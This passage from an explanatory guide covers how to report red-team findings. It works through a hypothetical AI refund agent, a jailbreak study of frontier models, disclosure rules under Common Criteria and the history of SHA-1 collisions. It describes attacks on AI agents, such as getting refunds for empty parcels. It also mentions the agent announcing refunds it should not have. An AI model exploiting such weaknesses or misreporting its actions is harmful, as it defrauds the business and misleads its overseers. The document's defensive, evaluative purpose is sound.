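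The marks also have to appear in the summary, where most people will look. Franco's executive summary says that fixed disguises almost never worked, "despite roughly 50 000 attempts against each model", but the results table shows that Fable 5.1 was never tested with them. A careful reader can correct the sentence, because the same summary mentions elsewhere that Fable 5.1 underwent only two kinds of attack. A journalist who copies the sentence will wrongly report that Fable 5.1 was tested with fixed disguises.

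The report is more useful if it gives the reason for each gap. Franco explains that one set of attacks on Fable 5.1 ended because it cost too much. Readers can then tell that a bigger budget would fill the gap and that the attacks hadn't proved hopeless.

### A filled-in report for the refund agent

The shop's testers can now report two familiar weaknesses: the £100 limit applies to each chat, and anyone with an administrator's password can raise it. For an exploitable weakness, suppose that on Friday afternoon the testers read the records of a trial the shop had run a month earlier. The agent had refunded 14 items, all honestly returned, as soon as the courier recorded delivery and before anyone at the warehouse opened the parcel. The shop cannot take a refund back.

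A customer who returned an empty box would very probably get the money too. The attack costs only the postage, and a customer could learn when the shop pays from one honest return. The testers had no parcels to send and couldn't try the attack, so this isn't an exploit, but the evidence suggests that it meets every test for leverage.

The example leaves out second accounts and the agent's habit of announcing refunds that it shouldn't, each of which would need its own entry.

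*Part 1: Result*

> Four testers attacked version 1.3 of the refund agent for five days, posing as ordinary customers and using only typed messages. They got no undeserved refund in the 400 chats that they could check against the payment record. They could not score 12 other chats, in which the agent announced a refund. In a rehearsal, the team exploited six of the eight planted weaknesses that typed messages could reach. Together, these results are moderate evidence that typed chat has no exploitable weakness of similar difficulty, but they are not evidence about photographs or returned parcels. Part 2 lists one exploitable, one residual and one unresolved weakness. The team advises the shop to fix the exploitable one before release.

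*Part 2: Weaknesses of the agent*

| | Exploitable | Residual | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | The agent pays for a return before anyone opens the parcel | An administrator's password is enough to raise the £100 limit | The £100 limit applies to each chat, not to each customer |
| Evidence | Records of 14 honest returns in last month's trial | The settings page, which an engineer showed the team | A tester noticed it on Thursday and an engineer confirmed it |
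| What the team tried | Nothing | Nothing | An attack that it did not finish |
| Why no exploit resulted | The team had no parcels to send | The team posed as customers, who have no such password | The week ended |
| What the judgement relies on | No other protection that the team knows of | Only two employees have the password | Nothing yet; the payment system may reject a second refund on the same order |
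| What would change it | Inspection before payment | A leaked password, or concern about dishonest staff | An afternoon's test with a working payment system |
| Owner | Head of returns | Head of IT | Payments engineer |
| Confidence | High: the agent paid early all 14 times | High for customers; the team did not assess staff | High that the limit works this way; no view on whether a customer could profit |

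*Part 3: Limits of the campaign*

> The testers did not try photographs, because the instructions covered only typed messages, or returned parcels, because the test shop had no warehouse. Twelve chats held on Wednesday while the test payment system was offline were not scored. The testers shared ideas and adapted their messages, so the 400 chats should not count as 400 independent trials. They had no access to the agent's source code.

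The word "moderate" in the first part is based on a calculation. The team found six of the eight planted weaknesses, which gives a detection rate of 75 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 0.25 if the team never wrongly reports an exploit. Someone who thought that typed chat had a 50 per cent chance of containing an exploit should lower that to 20 per cent. With only eight planted weaknesses, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 35 to 97 per cent, so the revised chance could be anywhere from 39 down to 3 per cent. Real weaknesses may also be harder to find than planted ones, and the 12 unscored chats are a reason for some extra concern. "Strong evidence" would therefore overstate the result. The shop's manager can ask to see the figures behind "moderate".

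None of the 400 chats tested the empty parcel, so the clean result has no bearing on it. The report covers the two in separate parts so that a manager doesn't mistakenly decide that 400 failed attempts outweigh one worrying record.

### Wording that fits the evidence

A single sentence can undo a careful table. Each row below gives three ways to describe one of the shop's findings.

| Claims too much | The evidence supports | Claims too little |
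|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trick the agent into paying. | Four testers got no undeserved refund in the 400 typed chats that they could score. | The results were inconclusive. |
| We found no problems with photographs. | We did not test photographs. | The test had some limitations. |
| The £100 limit is secure. | A customer without an administrator's password cannot raise the limit in the settings. | The limit may be vulnerable. |
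| We could not exploit the per-chat limit. | We ran out of time before learning whether the payment system refunds an order twice. | The per-chat limit is a theoretical concern. |
| Our tests exposed no weakness in returns. | The agent would probably pay a customer who returned an empty box. | The shop could improve its returns process. |

"We could not exploit it" suggests that the testers tried and that something stopped them. They should write this only when that happened, and name the defence that stopped them. Otherwise, they should write "we did not exploit it".

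The sentences on the right leave out information that the team has, even though they look modest. "The results were inconclusive" omits the 400 failed attacks, and "the test had some limitations" would be true of any test. Both protect the writer from blame without helping the manager decide whether to release the agent.

A report can also overstate danger. Franco concludes that "even the best, most-tested frontier models remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", but the study covers only three models from one developer. Each gave hundreds of answers that the judges considered harmful, so a conclusion limited to those three models would still be alarming.

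Elsewhere Franco is more careful than most. The finding that Fable 5.1 is less robust than Opus 4.8 depends on how many of the five judges have to agree. If one or two are enough, Fable 5.1 comes out as the more robust model, so Franco advises anyone who quotes the comparison to state how many judges had to agree. The limitations appear under the heading "Read before quoting any single number", but only after ten pages of numbers. A red team would do better to put each caution next to the figure it qualifies.

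### Who should see the list?

Somebody has to decide who may read the list of weaknesses. The shop's manager needs all of it. A company thinking of buying the same refund agent would also want to see it, but a dishonest customer could use it to seek refunds they aren't owed.

Buyers have a good claim to know about the remaining weaknesses, because they may use the product in surroundings that the testers never considered, where attackers could exploit those weaknesses. When someone finds a new flaw, buyers also need to know enough about the products they own to tell whether they are affected. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, point out that researchers have discovered critical vulnerabilities even in products certified at high levels, including flaws that let attackers recover secret keys. It was then hard to work out which other certified products had the same flaw,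 because the certification documents were unstructured and didn't make clear how the products were related.

Regulators need the list because a developer who alone decides what outsiders may see can withhold embarrassing findings by claiming they are dangerous to disclose. Kaur argues that better methods cannot remove this conflict of interest and that independent evaluation is the way to deal with it.

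Publication can also lead to better designs. The OpenAI team that studied AI debate described the problem of obfuscated arguments before it had a fix, and other researchers later designed a protocol to address it. Publishing the problem carried little risk because debate was a research proposal and there was no product to attack.

Publishing a weakness in a product that is in use can make an attack easier. Common Criteria warns that readily available information may substantially increase what a given attacker can do. Under its point system, an attack that needs one expert for a month, easy-to-get equipment, unlimited access and sensitive knowledge of the product scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 7 for knowledge. The total of 17 is in the Moderate category, so a product that has to resist only Enhanced-Basic attackers passes and the weakness is residual.

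If the developer publishes the sensitive knowledge, the 7 points disappear and the score falls to 10, which is Enhanced-Basic. The weakness becomes exploitable even though the product hasn't changed. If publication also halves the time the expert needs, the score falls to 8 and even a Basic attacker could exploit the weakness.

How many points are lost depends on what the developer reveals. Common Criteria also cautions against assuming that a weakness is easy to exploit just because it can be identified from public information. A thief would learn almost nothing from "An administrator can raise the refund limit," but it would help him to know the name of the employee who keeps the password on a note under her keyboard.

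Certification schemes deal with this conflict by requiring more than one document. Under the European Union's scheme, for example, which builds on the Common Criteria and is set out in law, the testing laboratory first writes an evaluation technical report. The regulation defines this report as presenting "the findings, verdicts and justifications" from the evaluation (EUR-Lex, 2025). It lists the exploitable and residual vulnerabilities, and laboratories and certification bodies normally keep it confidential. The certification body then uses it to write a public certification report.

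Under Common Criteria, even the confidential report should give only an overview of the approach, the configuration, the depth of testing and the results. The steps for repeating a test belong in the evaluators' separate test documentation.

The 2024 text of the regulation on EUR-Lex requires the public report to include, among other things, the product's exact version and settings during the evaluation, the level of vulnerability analysis, and the assumptions about how and where people will use the product. It does not require a list of residual vulnerabilities. A buyer can therefore learn that a product resisted Enhanced-Basic attackers without learning that the laboratory found a weakness that attackers one category higher could exploit.

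The section on assumptions can fill part of this gap. Under the regulation, it should be clear enough for users to make informed decisions about the risks. Many residual weaknesses are harmless only because of an assumption. The shop could publish the sentence "Customers must never have access to an administrator's password" without describing what the password does. A buyer who gives out such passwords freely would then know that the assurance doesn't apply.

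The EU scheme also sensibly limits what developers may cut from the public version of the security target, the document that sets out what the product claims to do. They may remove proprietary technical details, but not the threats, the assumptions or anything else readers need to understand the product's security and the scope of the evaluation. The shortened document gets its own identifier, and the certification body has to check it against the full one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) went further by requiring the EU's cybersecurity agency to publish the security target for every certificate, on the ground that the document is key to understanding what the evaluation covered.

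AI developers could adopt the same arrangement without waiting for a law. An outside assessor would read the full list under a duty of confidentiality and confirm that the public summary represents it fairly. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a team justify any details it withholds or delays. Readers could then distinguish a weakness awaiting repair from one the developer prefers not to discuss.

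Franco shows how much a team can publish while withholding the most dangerous material. It names the subjects on which each model is weakest and prints the beginnings of some harmful replies, but removes the usable content. The list of weak subjects could help a company choose between the models, but it could also help an attacker choose which one to target. The benefit to the company outweighs this risk only if attackers could easily have found the weak subjects without the list. Franco's results suggest that they could, since most successful attacks needed only one or two steps and no human expert.

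How much to disclose depends on which of the three classes a weakness belongs to. For an exploitable weakness, the developer should immediately tell the people who can fix it and keep the details from the public until they have fixed it, unless users need a warning to protect themselves. For a residual weakness, the public version should state the conditions that keep it harmless. For an unresolved weakness, it should say that a question is open and when the developer expects an answer. The shop's public summary could report one weakness under repair, one that requires control of the administrator's password to exploit, and one that is unresolved until the developer tests the payment system.

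## How long does the judgement that a weakness is harmless last?

The shop's testers called the administrator's password a residual weakness because no customer has it. That judgement will be wrong once an employee leaks the password. A judgement based on how hard an attack is can go out of date even if nobody changes the design, because attackers find easier methods and computers improve. The fingerprinting algorithm SHA-1 is a good example because cryptographers published how much computation the best known attack required at nearly every step.

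### How attacks on SHA-1 became affordable

SHA-1 turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 160 binary digits. Digital signature programs sign such a fingerprint instead of the whole file. If somebody can make a harmless file and a harmful file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

Finding a SHA-1 collision by random search takes about 2^80 calculations. *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005) described a method that needs fewer than 2^69, making it about 2,000 times faster.

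Wang and colleagues' attack on SHA-1 needed about 2^69 calculations, which was still far too many to run. Steven Bellovin called it "probably not a practical threat today". In a mailing-list reply, *SHA-1 cracked*, Kaminsky (2005) pointed out that anyone able to do 2^69 calculations could have broken MD5, an older hash function, by brute force with 2^64. But Wang and colleagues had found real collisions in a version of SHA-1 that mixed each block of data in 58 steps instead of the full 80.

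The table lists later attacks alongside the official decisions. The effort figures come mainly from *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) and *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin). Most of the official dates come from NIST's dated list of its advice (NIST, 2022).

| Date | Best new attack | Effort | Official decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | A collision, on paper | Under 2^69 | NIST tells US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and to use its successors after 2010 |
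| 2011–13 | A cheaper collision, on paper | 2^61 | NIST deprecates SHA-1 for new signatures in 2011; a ban follows at the end of 2013 |
| 2015 | A collision in SHA-1's inner function only | 2^57.5, or 64 graphics processors for about ten days | An industry body withdraws a proposal to extend the issue of SHA-1 certificates |
| 2017 | First public collision in full SHA-1 | 2^63.1, or about 6,500 years on one ordinary processor and 100 on one graphics processor | The ban on new signatures is already in force |
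| 2020–22 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4, or 900 graphics processors for two months | In December 2022 NIST sets the end of 2030 as the deadline for leaving SHA-1 altogether |

The exponents aren't strictly comparable, because researchers measured them on different hardware. An estimate on paper can also be too low as well as too high. The 2017 collision took over four times as many calculations as the 2^61 estimate it was based on. Stevens and colleagues attributed this to the inefficiency of graphics processors and of a search spread over several data centres. They also found the second half of the attack much harder to construct than the literature had suggested.

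The 2020 attack, a chosen-prefix collision, is more dangerous than the ordinary collision of 2017. The attacker picks two different beginnings and then computes endings that make the two files' fingerprints match, whereas an ordinary collision gives him little control over the parts that differ. Leurent and Peyrin used this to show that somebody could get a signature on his own encryption key and transfer it to a key in a victim's name. They put the cost at about $45,000, though they paid $75,000, partly because they lost time preparing the attack. An ordinary collision would by then have cost about $11,000.

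In 2013, the best published estimate of the work needed for a chosen-prefix collision was 2^77.1. That figure fell by a factor of roughly 13,000 over the next seven years, while improvements between 2017 and 2020 reduced the work for ordinary collisions by a factor of only about 11. Someone tracking only ordinary collisions would have missed most of the progress on chosen-prefix collisions, the more important attack.

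### Why cryptographers publish attacks that nobody can run

Publication lets other people check an attack and measure how fast it improves. In August 2005 the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that programming the attack would expose hidden problems and reveal improvements. In *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (2005), he repeated a saying that he attributed to the US National Security Agency: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." Over the next few years, anyone responsible for a system that used SHA-1 could see the safety margin shrink as research teams found real collisions in versions with 64, 70, 73 and finally 75 of the 80 steps. Wang and colleagues had estimated that a collision at 70 steps would take just under 2^50 calculations, and a later team needed 2^44.

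An early warning also leaves time to build a replacement. In August 2004, after researchers had broken several other hash functions, NIST (2004) issued comments whose title referred to "the Continued Security Provided by SHA-1". The attack on SHA-1 followed within six months. NIST already had a successor family, SHA-2, and while attacks on SHA-1 were still impractical, it began a public competition that produced a further alternative, SHA-3, in 2015.

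Secrecy wouldn't have kept the method from the best-funded attackers, though publishing does give it to attackers who might not have found it. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that investigators have linked to governments. It infected Windows computers using a signature that its makers had forged with a chosen-prefix attack on MD5 that was secret at the time. The cost of the cheapest published attack is therefore only an upper limit on what the best attacker has to spend.

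Researchers can also publish a weakness without publishing the tool that exploits it. Stevens and colleagues held back their source code to give people time to add protections. Leurent and Peyrin did the same. They also warned the developers of GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, in May 2019 and told them about the actual collision on 1 October. A version of GnuPG that rejected new SHA-1 identity signatures came out on 25 November, before the public announcement.

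### Why users moved late anyway

SHA-1's users had 12 years' notice before the first public collision, and many were still using it three years later. Leurent and Peyrin reported that about 3 per cent of the million most popular websites, and about 17 per cent of servers that accept remote logins through the SSH protocol, used SHA-1 to sign the opening exchange of a secure connection.

They give three reasons for the delay: nobody produced a collision for over a decade, ordinary collisions are hard to use against a real system, and migration is expensive. Migration is expensive partly because it requires coordination. A website that drops SHA-1 loses visitors whose old devices don't support anything newer, so websites and visitors wait for each other to upgrade. Keeping SHA-1 as a rarely used option isn't safe, because an attacker who controls the connection may be able to force both sides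 to fall back on it.

Some users had good reason to stay with SHA-1, because a collision doesn't help an attacker in every application. NIST's 2006 notice let agencies keep using it to authenticate messages with a secret key and to generate random numbers. In *Openssl 3.5 FIPS and SHA-1*, Goldman (2026) asked on a mailing list whether SHA-1 was still approved, and another developer replied that it was, for uses where collisions don't matter. The same weakness can be exploitable in one use and residual in another, so an entry in a red-team report should name the use it covers.

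The rest of the delay is harder to defend. For years people could truthfully say that nobody had produced a collision, just as a developer can truthfully say that a red team found no exploit. But the published attack had already shown that producing one required only enough money, so the lack of a collision was mainly evidence that nobody had yet spent it.

### Four causes of change and how to notice them

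One of four common reasons a residual weakness becomes exploitable is that attacks come to need fewer resources. Each reason can have a trigger, a specific event that requires somebody to judge the weakness again.

| What changes | Example | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks get cheaper | The falling cost of SHA-1 collisions | Somebody publishes an attack that costs less than a limit stated in the report |
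| Another protection disappears | An unpredictable serial number stops a chosen-prefix attack on a website's certificate | The issuer changes how it numbers certificates |
| The design gains a new use | Git, a tool that tracks changes to software, uses SHA-1 to label files, but a signed Git record depends on it for security | A new feature relies on the weak part |
| An easier attack stops working | TLS, which protects web connections, dropped MD5 after an attack, and left SHA-1 as the weakest option | The owner releases a fix for an easier attack |

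The last cause is the easiest to overlook because it comes from successfully fixing other weaknesses. In AI debate, for example, obfuscated arguments became worth using only after the rules had stopped simpler tricks.

A trigger for review must be an event that someone can tell has happened, so "review if circumstances change" is too vague. For the administrator's password, the shop could write "review if a third employee gets the password", which the head of IT can check against a list of accounts.

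A limit on attack cost has to leave time for repair. Let C be the cost of the cheapest known attack, B the most that the expected attacker can spend, and H the time in which the cost halves. The time left is then

H × log₂(C / B)

If an attack costs 16 times what the attacker can spend and the cost halves every year, he can afford it in four years. That is plenty of time for the shop, which can change a refund rule in a week, but far too little to replace a function built into payment terminals all over the world.

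H is the weak point of this calculation. Stevens and colleagues recount Schneier's 2012 forecast that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Those figures imply that the cost halves every 18 months. At that rate, a collision would have cost about $70,000 in early 2020, more than six times the $11,000 that Leurent and Peyrin calculated. The forecast allowed for cheaper computing but assumed that the method of attack would stay the same. It also used a large cloud provider's prices, whereas Leurent and Peyrin rented cheap gaming hardware.

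### What happens when AI halves the time an attack takes

The attacks on SHA-1 needed a great deal of computing power, but many attacks on products mostly need skilled people. AI systems may reduce the amount of skilled work people have to do. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, report that their AI agent cuts the time needed to prepare attacks on AI models from weeks to hours. They work for the company that built the agent, and nobody independent has confirmed the figure. It also applies to assembling known attacks, which is easier than discovering new ones.

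Franco's automated attacks on Anthropic's models are better evidence, because most of the successful ones needed no human expert. Neither source measures how quickly the cost of attacking a single product falls, so a tester has to assume a value for H and check how much the judgement depends on it.

The Common Criteria points for attack potential make that easy. In the earlier example of an attack by one expert, the factors other than time add up to 7 points.

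| Time the expert needs | Points for time | Total | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 13 | 20 | High |
| Two months | 7 | 14 | Moderate |
| One month | 4 | 11 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Two weeks | 2 | 9 | Basic |

Each halving of the time needed lowers this attack by a whole category. A product that must withstand Moderate attackers passes if the attack takes four months but fails if it takes two. If the same tools also let a proficient person replace the expert, the total falls by another 3 points, so one halving takes the four-month attack from 20 points to 11, two categories lower.

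The points can also hide a change. Anything over six months scores 19, so an attack whose duration falls from 16 months to eight keeps the same total of 26, which is Beyond High. Halving the duration again, to four months, cuts the total to 20. A reader who saw only the points would think the attack had suddenly become much easier, although it had been getting easier at a constant rate. Testers should therefore record the estimated time as well as the score.

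### What happened to certified products

Janovsky and colleagues matched 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with the US government's database of publicly reported vulnerabilities and linked 362 of the certified products to at least one vulnerability. Of these vulnerabilities, 59 per cent became public after the product's certification date. The researchers left out smartcards at this stage because smartcard makers seldom report flaws to the database, and the counts for other products are a lower bound. In a sample they checked by hand, 89 per cent of the matches were right.

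The 59 per cent shows that a certificate describes what people knew on one date. It doesn't measure how often evaluators wrongly dismissed a weakness, because many of the flaws may have been unknown when the laboratory did its work, and some may lie in parts of the product it didn't have to examine. A more demanding vulnerability analysis correlated with less severe flaws (−0.34) but hardly with fewer flaws (−0.08).

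Common Criteria has a procedure for changes after certification, called assurance continuity. The vendor analyses the effect of a change, and if it counts as minor, the certification body can issue a maintenance update without repeating the whole evaluation. The vendor's analysis stays confidential. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability, and three kinds of case worried them:

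- One update changed the manual so that users would leave a vulnerable feature switched off, which suggests that the flaw was still in the product.
- Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after certification, although all three had been public before the product got its certificate.
- Several stated that a vulnerability was outside the scope of the evaluation, for reasons given only in the confidential analysis.

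Any of these decisions may have been right, but a buyer can't tell without seeing the reasoning. Janovsky and colleagues recommend that vendors publish the analysis and list every vulnerability they considered.

Certificates also don't seem to end because of new flaws. The researchers found 43 that were valid for less than a year, which suggests they were withdrawn early, but only two of the products they covered had a publicly reported vulnerability.

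### Expiry dates or triggers?

A fixed expiry date doesn't depend on anybody noticing a new attack, so it offers some protection against attackers who keep their methods secret, as Flame's makers did. It also lets people plan, as with NIST's 2030 deadline, which gives vendors eight years to prepare. But the people who set a date don't know how fast attacks will improve, and they may extend it when it becomes inconvenient. In 2006 NIST told agencies to use SHA-1's successors for signatures after 2010, but it didn't ban SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013.

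A trigger, such as a new cost estimate, can work much faster. In October 2015 browser makers and certificate issuers were voting on a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year. Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin (2015), in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, urged them to reject it because they estimated that a full collision would cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing time. The sponsors withdrew the proposal almost at once. The 2005 attack had no such effect on most users, perhaps because it came without a cost estimate that anyone could compare with a criminal's budget.

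News of a trigger also has to reach the right person. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in a software library that smartcard chips used to generate secret keys. A warning went to all EU member states on 20 June, but it named two affected products and not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia's identity cards contained a different chip with the same library. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. The owner of a weakness in a component is more likely to recognise a warning if the trigger is written as "a flaw in this version of the library" instead of "a flaw in this product".

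The choice between dates and triggers depends on why the weakness is residual. If the reason is a fact about the product, such as a closed port or a missing component, it stays true until somebody changes the product, so a trigger tied to that change works well. If the reason is that the attack costs too much, the judgement gets weaker every month even though nothing visible happens. It then needs an expiry date as well as a trigger. The judgement should last for the shortest time in which the testers think the cost could plausibly halve, minus the time a repair would take. If nobody has repeated the estimate by then, the weakness should be classed as unresolved again.

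Repeated reviews take time away from looking for new weaknesses, and a tired reviewer may copy the old answer with a new date. The shop can limit both problems by asking for a single number, such as the price of the cheapest attack currently known.
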